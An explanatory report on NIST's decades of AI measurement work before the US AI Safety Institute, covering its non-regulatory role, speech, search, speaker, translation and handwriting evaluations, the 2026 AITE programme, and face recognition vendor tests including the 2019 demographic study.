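# NIST's work on measuring AI before the US AI Safety Institute

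## What is NIST, and what does measuring AI involve?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the national measurement laboratory of the United States. It is part of the Department of Commerce, keeps the country's standards for units such as the metre and the kilogram, and helps industry and government agree on technical specifications. It also tests software, including artificial intelligence (AI). NIST began testing speech recognition programs in the 1980s and later tested text search, face recognition and other kinds of AI.

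In November 2023, when the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to examine the most capable AI models, NIST had been measuring AI for more than three decades. By then it had its test methods, AI duties under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published that January. Judging how well these prepared NIST for the new job requires looking at the years from the first speech tests to the announcement.

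President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI". NIST's old AI topic page is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so "SI" in a recent NIST document means AI in general, not a machine that surpasses humans.

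### An agency that does not regulate

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. According to the agency's own history (NIST, 2009), American measurement then lagged behind that of Britain and Germany, which hurt American industry. In 1988 Congress gave the bureau its present name and broadened its role to include helping companies develop and adopt technology. Its main campuses are in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado. The president appoints the director, who also holds the rank of Under Secretary of Commerce. The Senate confirmed the present director, the mechanical engineer Arvind Raman, in May 2026, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a budget hearing.

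By law, NIST serves as a laboratory and a convenor. Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), it has custody of the national standards of measurement and keeps them compatible with those of other countries. It develops methods for testing materials, equipment and systems. It also certifies and sells reference materials, which are samples with known properties that laboratories use to check their instruments. Finally, it works with industry on voluntary consensus standards, which are technical specifications that interested parties agree on in an open process. Following them is optional unless a law or contract requires it.

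The list doesn't include the power to license products, inspect companies or fine anyone. NIST has long called itself a "non-regulatory federal agency", and in a 2006 brochure it wrote that it "does not set standards, but recommends standards" to regulators and to the bodies that do set them. Under a 1995 law, NIST has coordinated federal agencies' use of private-sector standards, but it has no control over what those agencies do, according to StandardsPortal's *U.S. Standards System*.

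The one real exception is the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which are security standards for federal computer systems. The best known specifies the Advanced Encryption Standard, which banks and phone makers also use. NIST writes a FIPS when a statute requires it, or when the government has a compelling need and no acceptable voluntary consensus standard exists, according to NIST's *Procedures for Developing FIPS (Federal Information Processing Standards) Publications*. The Secretary of Commerce approves the text. A separate statute on federal information security makes many of these standards compulsory for federal agencies, companies with government contracts, and state agencies that run federal programmes such as Medicaid, according to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*. The standards do not cover military and intelligence systems, and other private firms use them by choice. The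 AI Risk Management Framework is not a FIPS.

NIST's money comes from Congress. An authorization permits Congress to spend up to a stated sum on some purpose. An appropriation provides the money, usually for one year, and it can be far smaller than the authorization or never come. So a law said to give NIST money for AI may only have authorized it. A president's budget request has even less force than an authorization because it is only a proposal. For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked for $853.9 million for NIST, less than half of the $1,847.1 million that Congress had appropriated for 2026.

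Even the appropriated total can mislead, because about $663 million of the 2026 figure was for one-time projects that Congress had specified. The 2025 total was $1,156.9 million, of which $857.2 million went to the account that pays for NIST's laboratories, including its AI work. In 2012 the whole agency received $750.8 million.

### How a voluntary document gets used

An agency like NIST has influence only when others choose to rely on its work. The Cybersecurity Framework is a good example, and is closely related to what NIST later wrote for AI. NIST published the first version in February 2014 as a guide for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. It sorts the work of securing a computer system under five headings (identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) and points to existing technical standards for each. Industry contributed heavily, and NIST received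 hundreds of detailed suggestions and comments on its requests for information and its drafts.

In December 2014 Congress wrote this way of working into NIST's statute, with limits. NIST must look for an approach that operators may adopt voluntarily. It may not require specific solutions or particular products, or dictate how anyone designs or manufactures a product. Federal, state and local agencies may not use what a company tells NIST during this work to regulate that company. This last limit presumably helps NIST learn about weaknesses that a company would hide from its regulator.

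Regulators used the document anyway. In 2023 the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office, asked companies about overlapping cybersecurity rules. Respondents wanted regulators to "continue to focus on aligning" with approaches like the NIST framework, according to ONCD's *Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization RFI Summary* (2024), which implies that some regulators were already doing so. Respondents had a practical reason to want this, since a shared framework meant less paperwork. A council representing the financial industry reported that many chief information security officers spent 30 to 50 percent of their time, or more, on regulatory compliance. These responses are good evidence that the framework is convenient, but weaker evidence that it improves security.

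State laws have given the framework a role in court. Under the Ohio Revised Code, a company that customers sue after a data breach has an affirmative defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The company has to prove the defence, but if it does, the claim fails even if the breach happened as alleged. Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis (2023) see such laws as filling a gap left by Congress, which has given little guidance on what "reasonable" security is. By October 2025 six states had laws like these, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering Legal Protection* (2025). The article describes the benefit as protection from punitive damages, but Ohio's defence covers the whole tort claim.

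So a judge in Ohio may have to decide whether a company conformed to a document that NIST offered as advice. NIST gained no new power from this. The Ohio legislature gave the document its legal effect in the state and could remove that effect.

### What a measurement needs

The Cybersecurity Framework organises what a company does and doesn't produce numbers, unlike NIST's older work. A number counts as a measurement only if it comes with a defined quantity, a procedure for finding it, a reference to compare against, and a stated uncertainty, meaning how far off the result might be.

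A drunk-driving case in New Jersey illustrates all four. The quantity is the concentration of alcohol in a driver's blood, which police infer from the driver's breath with a machine called the Alcotest. Twice a year, a technician calibrates each machine with a solution heated to about 34 degrees Celsius, the temperature of human breath. The reference is a thermometer with "NIST-traceable" readings, which the technician must use to check the solution's temperature. Traceability means that an unbroken chain of comparisons, each with a known uncertainty, connects the thermometer to NIST's own temperature standard.

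The procedure allows an error of 0.2 degrees. An expert witness said that an error of a full degree could change the blood-alcohol reading by up to 7 percent, Courthouse News reported. The legal limit for most drivers is 0.08 percent, so a 7 percent error could put a driver whose true level was 0.075 just over the limit. If the effect is proportional, the permitted 0.2-degree error would raise the same driver's reading only to about 0.076.

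According to *State v. Cassidy*, prosecutors indicted a state police coordinator in 2016 for leaving out the traceable thermometer when he calibrated machines in five counties. In November 2018 the Supreme Court of New Jersey unanimously threw out the conviction of Eileen Cassidy, one of the affected drivers. It held that results from machines calibrated this way were inadmissible, without having to find that any particular reading was wrong. The Supreme Court of New Jersey (2019) put the number of affected cases at 20,667, of which more than 13,000 had ended in a finding of guilt. NIST had no authority over the police, the manufacturer or the court, but its temperature standard was the basis for trusting the readings.

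### Why AI is awkward to measure

The legal definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, including chatbots and programs that transcribe phone calls. People usually measure such systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, and a metric, the formula that turns a system's answers into a score. Benchmarks and metrics are not hard to produce, but the score depends on the system, the task, the data and the conditions of use, and it can change a great deal when any of them changes.

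A hypothetical program that reads chest X-rays for signs of disease flags 90 percent of patients who are ill and wrongly flags 10 percent of those who are healthy. On a benchmark with 500 ill patients and 500 healthy ones, it flags 450 of the ill and 50 of the healthy, so 90 percent of its flags are right. In a screening clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 are ill, the same program, unchanged, flags 9 of the ill and 99 of the 990 healthy, so only about 8 percent of its flags are right.

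The choice of metric can mislead just as badly. In that clinic, a program that never flagged anybody would be correct for 990 patients out of 1,000, or 99 percent. It would still be useless, because it would miss all 10 patients it should have flagged.

References are also weaker, because there is no physical standard for a correct transcript or diagnosis. Evaluators normally compare a system's output with answers that people have written down, which are usually called "ground truth" even though they can be wrong. Two careful transcribers may disagree about a mumbled word, and two radiologists about a shadow on a scan. Errors in the reference limit how well a system can score, and once systems are good, much of their remaining measured error can come from mistakes by the people who labelled the data.

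Part of the uncertainty is easy to calculate. If a system gets a proportion *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error of its score is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 90 percent on 1,000 questions, that is 0.95 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 88 to 92, so a rival's 91 percent on a similar test is weak evidence that it is better. But the formula accounts only for chance in which questions were on the test. It assumes that they are a fair sample of the questions the system will face in use, which is usually doubtful for AI. In the clinic example, the system's score is far outside any interval one could compute from the benchmark.

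Developers can also spoil a test by accident. If the test questions were in a model's training data, the model may have memorised the answers, so its score may not reflect how well it handles new questions. To avoid this, evaluators use sequestered data, which is test data they keep secret.

Much of NIST's AI testing combined this with a common task evaluation, in which many teams run their systems on the same task and data and a neutral party scores them all with the same metric. This also helps when the reference is weak, because mistakes in a transcript count against every team in roughly the same way, so the ranking can be sound even where the absolute scores are inaccurate.

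In a black-box test, the tester supplies inputs and sees only the outputs, with no access to the inside of the system. Companies like this because they can take part without revealing their code, and it suits an agency that cannot demand the code. But a black-box test gives little clue as to why a system failed, and no guarantee about inputs that nobody tried.

Some questions can't be answered with test data alone, so people also use testbeds, which are standing physical or virtual facilities for trying out systems under controlled conditions. NIST's list of its AI duties, *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, includes a 2022 instruction from Congress to establish testbeds for trustworthy AI.

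NIST calls all this checking TEVV, which stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification. The X-ray program would pass if its specification was to catch 90 percent of the ill and wrongly flag no more than 10 percent of the healthy. Validation checks that the system does the job its users need done. The program would very likely fail validation in the screening clinic, unless somebody was willing to follow up twelve flags for each real case.

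Validation is hardest for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The same model drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions, so there is no single task to test it on. Users also find further uses after release, and rewording a request can change the result. Because frontier models keep improving, a benchmark that separates the best models one year may be too easy the next. Speech recognition, where NIST began its work on measuring AI, was much easier to measure because it was one task and could be scored against a written transcript.

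## How did NIST test speech, search and vision systems before large language models?

Speech recognition has a clear right answer, the written transcript, but American researchers went a long time without an agreed way to score systems against it, and their sponsors lost patience. In 1969 John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, published a letter accusing the field of winning money through "glamour" and deceit. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for research with possible US military uses, kept funding some speech work until the mid-1970s, then stopped for about ten years.

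Around 1986 Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, started again on different terms. His research groups would all work on the same problem, and an outside body, NIST (then still the National Bureau of Standards), would grade them at regular intervals. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, argue that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

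### One round of testing

For the first task, Texas Instruments recorded 160 people reading more than 21,000 sentences aloud. The sentences were questions a naval officer might ask a database of ships, and they used only about 1,000 different words. The research groups, including Carnegie Mellon University and the contractor BBN, received most of the recordings with correct transcripts so that everyone could train on the same material, and NIST withheld the rest.

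For each test, the groups received new recordings without transcripts, ran their recognisers on them and returned the text by a fixed date. NIST scored every entry with the same software. The groups then met at a workshop, where they saw each other's error rates and explained how their systems worked. The tasks got harder over the years.

Shared training data kept groups from winning just by having more recordings. The metric was fixed in advance, so nobody could pick a flattering one afterwards, and the deadline left little time for tuning a system by hand. The workshop was probably just as important, because a group that did badly could then copy those that had done well.

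The metric was the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in the correct transcript. S counts substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), D counts deletions (missing words) and I counts insertions (extra words). Suppose a speaker reads "show me the ships in the gulf", which is seven words, and the recogniser returns "show me ships in the golf today". It has made one deletion (the first "the"), one substitution ("golf" for "gulf") and one insertion ("today"), so the word error rate is 3/7, or 43 percent.

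NIST's software aligned the two sentences before counting errors, because a position-by-position comparison would mark five of the seven words wrong when the missing "the" shifted everything after it. The software searched for the alignment with the lowest total penalty, with 4 points for a substitution and 3 for a deletion or an insertion. One substitution (4 points) was therefore chosen over a deletion plus an insertion (6 points). These penalties only determine the alignment, and every error counts as one in the final rate. The rate can exceed 100 percent if a system inserts enough words. It also treats all words alike, so transcribing "the" as "a" counts as much as transcribing "gulf" as "golf".

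DARPA moved from naval questions to business news read aloud, with vocabularies of up to 64,000 words, and then to Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. By the mid-1990s the best machines got about 4 percent of words wrong on the naval task, about 7 percent on business news and about 43 percent on Switchboard, where human listeners got about 4 percent wrong. The best system in NIST's 2000 evaluation got about 19 percent wrong on Switchboard. In 2016 researchers at Microsoft ran a new recogniser on the 2000 calls and got about 6 percent wrong, roughly level with professional transcribers. The 43 percent figure came from a different set of calls, so it is not directly comparable with the two later figures, but the drop is far too large to be explained by the change of calls.

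### Searching 750,000 documents

Speech recognition can be scored against a correct transcript, but search has no single correct answer. A search engine returns a ranked list of documents, and whether a document is useful depends on what the person wanted. Researchers had long dealt with this by using test collections, which consist of documents, a set of questions, and people's judgments about which documents are relevant to which question.

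The collections were tiny, though. The largest in common use before 1991 held about 12,000 documents, and this had commercial consequences, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010). In the late 1980s, Gerard Salton of Cornell University lobbied DIALOG, an online search company, to adopt some techniques from SMART, his system for ranking documents by statistical methods. DIALOG was reluctant because nobody had tried them on a large collection, so it could not tell whether better results would justify the cost of installing them.

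In 1991 DARPA asked NIST to build a collection of around a million documents, and NIST proposed a series of open workshops using it. Donna Harman, a NIST researcher who had studied under Salton, assembled about 750,000 documents and persuaded DARPA to let everyone use them. About 25 organisations took part in the first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992, and 66 took part in 1999.

TREC followed the same calendar each year. NIST chose the tasks, called tracks, in December. It sent out the documents around March and the questions in May or June, and participants had six to eight weeks to return their results. NIST released the scores in early autumn, and everyone met at its Gaithersburg campus in November. In the main track, NIST's assessors wrote 50 questions, called topics, each with a description of what would count as relevant. For each topic, participants returned the 1,000 documents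 their system ranked highest.

Judging every document against every topic was impractical. With 750,000 documents and 50 topics, a complete answer key would take 37.5 million judgments, or more than 150 years of full-time work at 30 seconds each.

TREC avoided judging every document by pooling, a method that Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed in Britain in 1975 but never got the money to try. According to lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, NIST took the top 100 documents for a topic from each submitted set of results, removed the duplicates, and had an assessor judge only what was left. If 25 groups send in one set each, the pool for a topic can't exceed 2,500 documents, and it is normally much smaller because systems find many of the same ones. Fifty topics then need at most 125,000 judgments, about half a year's work for one person at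 the same speed. NIST often hired retired intelligence analysts as assessors. Complete judging soon died out, and Soboroff (2010) knew of no fully judged retrieval collection later than one from 1998, which had 43,000 documents.

Scoring then used average precision, which rewards a system for putting relevant documents near the top:

AP = (1/R) × Σ P(k), summed over each rank k that holds a relevant document

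R is the number of relevant documents for the topic, and P(k) is the share of the first k results that are relevant. Suppose four documents are relevant, and a system lists three of them at ranks 1, 3 and 6 and misses the fourth. The precision is 1/1 at rank 1, 2/3 at rank 3 and 3/6 at rank 6. The sum is 2.17, and dividing it by 4 gives an average precision of 0.54. The same three documents at ranks 1, 2 and 3 would have scored 0.75. Averaging these scores over all the topics gives the mean average precision, which is usually the main figure reported.

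In pooling, the competitors' results help determine the answer key, because any document that no assessor judged counts as irrelevant. If the pool in the example had missed the document at rank 3, the system would have been credited with two of the three documents counted as relevant, and its score would have dropped to 0.44. Pooling could therefore penalize a new kind of system for finding good documents that older systems overlooked.

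Justin Zobel investigated this in 1998. He removed from the answer key the relevant documents that only one group had found, then rescored that group as if it had never taken part. He concluded that TREC's judgments were incomplete but still fair to systems outside the pool, according to slides from NIST. A stricter version of the test gave the same result for later collections. It also showed that the method depends on good and varied entries, so a pool from five similar systems might not be fair to a sixth.

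A second worry was that assessors disagree about what is relevant. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) compared different people's relevance judgments on the same topics. Two assessors typically agreed on fewer than half of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. Systems' scores changed depending on whose judgments were used, but their ranking hardly changed. A TREC score is therefore a good guide to which of two systems is better on that collection, but not to how many useful documents a searcher will get.

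### Voices and translations

In 1996 NIST began regular tests of speaker recognition, in which a system hears two recordings and decides whether the same person is talking. There are two ways to be wrong. A miss fails to spot a true match, and a false alarm reports a match that isn't there. NIST combined them in a detection cost:

Cost = C_miss × P_miss × P_target + C_fa × P_fa × (1 − P_target)

P_miss and P_fa are the system's two error rates. NIST chose the other three numbers, which are the weight given to each kind of error and P_target, the share of comparisons assumed to be true matches. At first NIST weighted a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm and assumed one true match per 100 comparisons. In its 2010 test it weighted the two errors equally and assumed one true match per 1,000.

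Changing these numbers can change which system ranks first. For example, under the old numbers, a system that misses 10 percent of matches with 1 percent false alarms scores 0.020, and one that misses 25 percent with 0.1 percent false alarms scores 0.026. Lower is better, so the first system wins. Under the new numbers they score 0.010 and 0.001, and the second wins. A police force checking one suspect's voice and an intelligence agency searching thousands of calls would be right to want different systems, and the formula at least makes the assumed use explicit.

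Translation is harder still to test, since a sentence has many good translations. In tests for DARPA from 2001, NIST relied largely on BLEU, a metric devised by IBM researchers. For each length from one to four words, BLEU finds the share of word sequences in the machine's output that also appear in human translations of the same text. It combines the four shares with a geometric mean, so a low value in any of them sharply lowers the score, and it applies a penalty to output that is too short. BLEU is inexpensive and gives the same answer every time, so a group can check a new idea overnight.

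In the 2005 test from Arabic to English, a statistical system from Google, then new to these evaluations, came first with a BLEU score of 0.51 out of a possible 1. Systran, a long-established company with a system of hand-written rules, scored 0.11. Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn found in 2006 that the entry human judges liked best in this test ranked only sixth on BLEU. People who knew English but no Arabic had edited that entry, so it read well but used different words from the reference translations. The three researchers also argued that BLEU underrated rule-based systems such as Systran's, so it probably overstated Google's lead. BLEU was fairly reliable for comparing versions of the same kind of system, which is mostly how research groups used it from day to day.

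### The handwriting behind MNIST

NIST's best-known contribution to machine learning is the collection of handwritten digits that other researchers rearranged into the MNIST data set. In 1992 NIST ran a test for the Census Bureau, which wanted machines to read forms filled in by hand. The training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high school students, whose writing was harder to read.

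Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs found this split unhelpful because they wanted to compare learning methods without the results depending on which group of writers had supplied the training digits. They mixed the two groups, scaled every digit to fit the same small square, and published 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing as MNIST, or "modified NIST". A simple linear classifier got 12 percent of the test digits wrong, and LeCun's 1998 neural network got just under 1 percent wrong. By 2012 the lowest error rate was 0.23 percent, or 23 images.

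Mixing the writers made MNIST better for comparing methods, but it removed NIST's test of how well a system reads handwriting from people unlike those who wrote its training examples. A bank or a census office would want to know how a system does on that test.

MNIST also departed from NIST's practice by publishing its test answers. Thousands of researchers then tuned their systems against the same 10,000 images for more than two decades. In 2019, Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou measured how much harm this had done by tracing the digits back to NIST's originals and rebuilding 50,000 test images that the makers of MNIST had prepared but never released. Error rates were slightly higher on these images than on the familiar ones, but the methods ranked in broadly the same order.

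### Did the tests help?

In 2008 NIST hired RTI International, a non-profit research institute, to estimate what TREC had been worth. Rowe and colleagues at RTI began with the cost-savings method of earlier NIST studies, asking search researchers how much labour and material TREC had saved them. The researchers couldn't answer, because without TREC many would have done different research. The economists asked them to put a monetary value on TREC instead.

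They recruited through the mailing lists of TREC and of SIGIR, the main professional society for search research, and got 404 responses. The analysis used the 93 from people who said they worked in the United States, of whom 61 were at universities and 28 at companies. Each respondent played a bidding game. The survey asked whether TREC had contributed at least a certain sum to their organisation's research, then raised the sum after a yes and lowered it after a no. The opening bid came from a formula:

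Y = (M + N × R × V × P) × X

To get each respondent's starting amount, the survey team multiplied the yearly cost of the search researchers the respondent could speak for, about $146,000 each, by a percentage that started at 50. They added the yearly fee for joining a data consortium, about $200,000 for a company and $20,000 for a university, and multiplied the total by the number of years of using TREC. A company with five such researchers and ten years of use would start at about $5.7 million.

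The answers added up to $105 million in benefits between 1991 and 2009, or $153 million after scaling up to include organisations that had not replied. After discounting at 7 percent a year, the benefits were between $3.35 and $5.07 for every dollar spent.

There are several reasons to doubt this estimate. Rowe and colleagues admit that people who had benefited were more likely to reply, and that the opening bid in a bidding game can sway the result. The lowest bid offered to companies was $200,000 a year, though respondents who reached it could then name their own figure. Company respondents accounted for $90 million of the $105 million, so a few high answers could change the total a lot. The costs include conference fees and travel but not the time researchers spent taking part, on the reasoning that they would have been doing research anyway. The comparison also assumes that nobody else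 would have set up anything similar.

Even TREC's cost is unclear, because the report gives it as $41.7 million in the text and $29.0 million in a table. The table is probably right, since Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) later gave about $29 million. If the larger figure were correct, the return per dollar would fall to roughly $2.30 to $3.50. TREC seems to have paid for itself, but the decimal places in the estimated return are not meaningful.

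Chris Buckley and colleagues, who had taken over work on the SMART search system, ran each year's version on the original 1992 collection. Its results improved by 20 to 25 percent a year on average. At that rate, results slightly more than double in four years, which fits NIST's statement that TREC participants doubled the useful documents returned for a given search. Easier questions can't explain the gain, because the collection stayed the same. Some of it may have come from familiarity with that collection, which was no longer secret.

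TREC also influenced commercial web search. In the mid-1990s Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was looking for a way to rank web pages, and colleagues pointed him to a formula that William Cooper had published at TREC. The formula became the basis of the search engine Inktomi. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told RTI that TREC had helped solve the field's two main problems, small data sets and the lack of standard methods. He added that TREC's influence on web search faded after about 2000 because its collections didn't keep up with the size of the web.

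The linguist Mark Liberman has offered an explanation for why this approach succeeded in speech and language research, though he is not a neutral witness because he directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes much of the data. In his account, Wayne's scheme let funding restart because an outside score protects a sponsor from the glamour and deceit that Pierce complained of. Automatic scoring then changed daily work, because a group could try a small change, see its score and keep whatever helped. Researchers grumbled at first about being tested like schoolchildren. In time, shared data and a shared metric gave them a common culture, and groups without DARPA money asked to join.

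David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford University, generalised the argument in *50 Years of Data Science*, a 2015 talk published in 2017. He called the method the common task framework and described it as the "secret sauce" of machine learning. He argued that machine learning did best in fields that used this framework, such as speech recognition and translation, and that statisticians had undervalued it because it produces predictions but no theory.

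Neither account has a control group. Computers got much faster and data sets much larger in the same years, and both changes would have cut error rates whatever DARPA did. Donoho also picks his examples from the successes. The most defensible claim is that the method shows early on which ideas work, so a field wastes less effort on the others.

The usual complaint about these tests is that teams end up working for the score. The 2005 translation test gives this some support, because a group that tuned its system to BLEU would have had little reason to produce the sentences readers liked best. Yearly tests also favour small, safe improvements over a new approach that might do worse for its first few years. Yadav and Bottou's result is reassuring on a narrower point, since it suggests that even decades of tuning to one test set barely changed the ranking. Secret, regularly renewed test data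 should reduce the effect of such tuning further, but it does not help if the metric measures the wrong thing.

The more serious limitation was that the tests used narrow tasks. Speech engineers estimated that a recogniser typically did two to four times worse in the field than in an evaluation. There was a similar gap in search. In 2000 William Hersh and colleagues had people do tasks with two search systems, one of which had scored much better in TREC-style tests, and found no significant difference in how well people performed. NIST slides describe test collections as abstractions of real search, useful for finding which of several methods is better. The tests did this well, but they were not designed to establish whether a system is good enough to rely on.

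### The AI Technology Evaluation of 2026

NIST still uses much of this method. On 27 July 2026 it announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a standing programme of tests on sequestered data. The first three tests are for vision-language models, which take in text and images and answer in text (NIST, 2026).

AITE keeps the neutral scorer, common data and fixed metrics of the 1980s, but most of the rest is different. It gives out no training data, because developers are expected to submit models they have already trained. Outside organisations may supply a task and its test data, and in return they get measurements of leading models on their own problem. The models go to the data, as in NIST's face recognition tests, so a hospital or police force could contribute material that it could never publish. NIST sets no yearly deadline. It tests models in the order they arrive,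 as capacity allows, and posts named results on a leaderboard. NIST (2026) expects to have hundreds of tasks eventually, but its road map does not provide for a workshop.

By August 2026 the results page listed only one model, an unnamed open "example model" released in autumn 2025. The table combines the task descriptions and trial numbers from NIST's *AITE Overview* with the scores from its *AITE Test Results*. Lower scores are better in every row.

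| Test | What the model has to do | Trials | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Judge from a measurement image whether a tiny electronic device has formed one dot, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Human genome | Judge from an image whether software has identified a set of genetic variants correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
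| Public safety | Judge from three video frames whether an emergency is taking place | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

The genome score gives equal weight to false alarms and misses. If it is their plain average, a coin toss would get 0.5, and the example model did worse than that. The quantum dot result may be no better than guessing. The model has to give a probability for each of three states. If the experts' labels put all the weight on one state and the error is averaged over the three numbers, answering "one third each" every time would score 0.22. The public safety test uses the same kind of cost function as the 1996 speaker tests. Its interval is wide for 3,000 trials, possibly because few of the clips show an emergency.

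Publishing intervals is good practice, and many AI leaderboards omit them. NIST still warns in its *FAQs* that a model's results on AITE "should not be expected to be similar" on new data and tasks. It hopes some generalisation will be possible, in some circumstances, once AITE has many more data sets.

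## What did NIST's face recognition tests find, and what did they change?

In the speech tests, NIST sent recordings to the research groups, and they sent back transcripts. For face recognition, companies sent their software to NIST instead, so that NIST could test it without sharing the photographs. The most useful photographs for testing were the government's own, from visa applications, border crossings and arrests, and giving millions of them to software companies would have been a serious breach of privacy.

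### From occasional rounds to a standing test

In the 1990s a government research programme called FERET (Face Recognition Technology) sponsored early algorithms, collected a shared set of photographs and used it to measure progress. The Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) followed in 2000 and evaluated commercial products. NIST said the test was meant to give federal and police agencies independent information about where and how to use the technology. More rounds followed every few years.

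In February 2017 NIST opened a permanent version of its face recognition test. Developers could submit an algorithm whenever it was ready, which NIST thought would fit their schedules better than a fixed test date. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017), an early report from the new programme, NIST promised continuous updates as algorithms arrived.

A developer writes software to fit an interface that NIST specifies and sends NIST the compiled version. NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs withheld from developers. The software converts each photograph into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face, and compares two templates to produce a similarity score. It isn't given any information about whether the two photographs show the same person.

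Developers must agree to let NIST publish the results under their names. Some people later wanted to copy this arrangement for language models. NIST's March 2020 update added five new developers, including the computer maker Acer, and new algorithms from seven earlier participants (NIST, 2020). By September 2022, 296 companies and laboratories had submitted 814 algorithms for one-to-one matching, according to the trade publication Biometric Update.

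### Two kinds of error

One-to-one verification checks whether two photographs show the same person. A phone does this when its owner unlocks it, and so does a passport gate. One-to-many identification compares one photograph with a database and returns any likely matches. Police use it to identify unknown people, and passport offices use it to catch people applying twice under different names.

In both cases the system's owner picks a threshold, T, and the system treats any pair that scores T or higher as a match. For one-to-one verification, two error rates follow:

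FMR(T) = different-person pairs scoring T or higher / all different-person pairs

FNMR(T) = same-person pairs scoring below T / all same-person pairs

FMR is the false match rate, and FNMR is the false non-match rate. At a passport gate, a false match lets an impostor through, while a false non-match holds up an honest traveller, who can usually try again.

Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. Suppose NIST runs a program on 10,000 same-person pairs and a million different-person pairs. At a threshold of 60, 50 of the same-person pairs score too low to match and 100 of the different-person pairs score high enough to match, so the FNMR is 0.5 percent and the FMR is 0.01 percent. Raising the threshold to 70 might cut the false matches to 10 but increase the missed matches to 150. A single "accuracy" figure therefore means very little without the threshold, and a vendor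 can make either rate look better by letting the other get worse.

One-to-many search needs a much stricter threshold because each search makes many comparisons. As a rough rule, the required false match rate is the share of searches allowed to return a wrong person, divided by the number of people in the database. If a passport office with a million faces on file will accept a wrong match in 1 percent of searches, it needs a false match rate of about 0.01/1,000,000, or one in 100 million.

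### How much the software improved

Face recognition improved greatly between 1993 and 2006. When set to allow one false match per 1,000 comparisons of different people, the best software failed to match 79 percent of same-person pairs in a 1993 test, 20 percent in 2002 and 1 percent in 2006. The photographs differed from test to test, and the later ones were probably easier in some respects, so these figures show the general direction but not the exact rate of improvement.

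Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) tested one-to-many search in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, using 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. The best algorithm failed to find the right person in about 0.2 percent of searches, compared with about 4 percent for the best algorithm in 2014.

Some of the remaining errors came from NIST's own test images, which it cleaned up in 2021 (NIST 2021). Most of the bad images were profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person. The cleanup lowered every algorithm's miss rate.

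As with the speech tests, it is hard to say how much of this progress NIST's testing caused, but the tests clearly showed buyers how much the vendors' performance differed.

### The 2019 study of demographic differences

By 2019 many people suspected that face recognition worked worse for some groups than for others, but there was little good evidence on commercial software. That December, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019; NISTIR 8280) reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The tests used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, which NIST had from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. They were US mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures taken at border crossings. The mugshots carried race labels. For the others the researchers had only country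 of birth, so they used people born in 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

In the largest experiment, each of 126 one-to-one algorithms made 195 billion comparisons between about 442,000 application portraits and another 442,000 of different people, so any match was false. The researchers set each algorithm's threshold in advance, using mugshots, to give three false matches per 100,000 comparisons. They applied that threshold to everybody because real systems nearly always use a single one.

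NIST then changed how it paired people. Earlier tests often paired strangers at random, so they might compare an old man's photograph with a young woman's. A real impostor would steal the passport of somebody who looked similar. When Grother and colleagues compared only people of the same sex, age group and country, the false match rate rose more than tenfold, so the older tests made the software look safer than it was.

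The false match rate also depended heavily on the country. For one of the more accurate algorithms, comparing people of the same sex and country gave a rate of 0.000046 for Polish faces and 0.0024 for Vietnamese faces, at the same threshold. The table shows what these rates would mean in two hypothetical situations.

| | Polish faces | Vietnamese faces |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | 0.000046 | 0.0024 |
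| Impostors accepted, if 100,000 try a compatriot's passport | about 5 | 240 |
| Average wrong matches in one search of 10,000 compatriots | 0.46 | 24 |

At a passport gate the absolute numbers are small, because impostors are rare. If one traveller in 10,000 were an impostor, a million Vietnamese travellers would include 100, and the gate would probably catch all of them. In the database search, every wrong match points to an innocent person. A Polish suspect who is not in the database would produce one wrong match in about every two searches, while a Vietnamese suspect would produce 24 each time. (A sensible operator would raise the threshold for such a search, but the gap between the groups would probably remain.)

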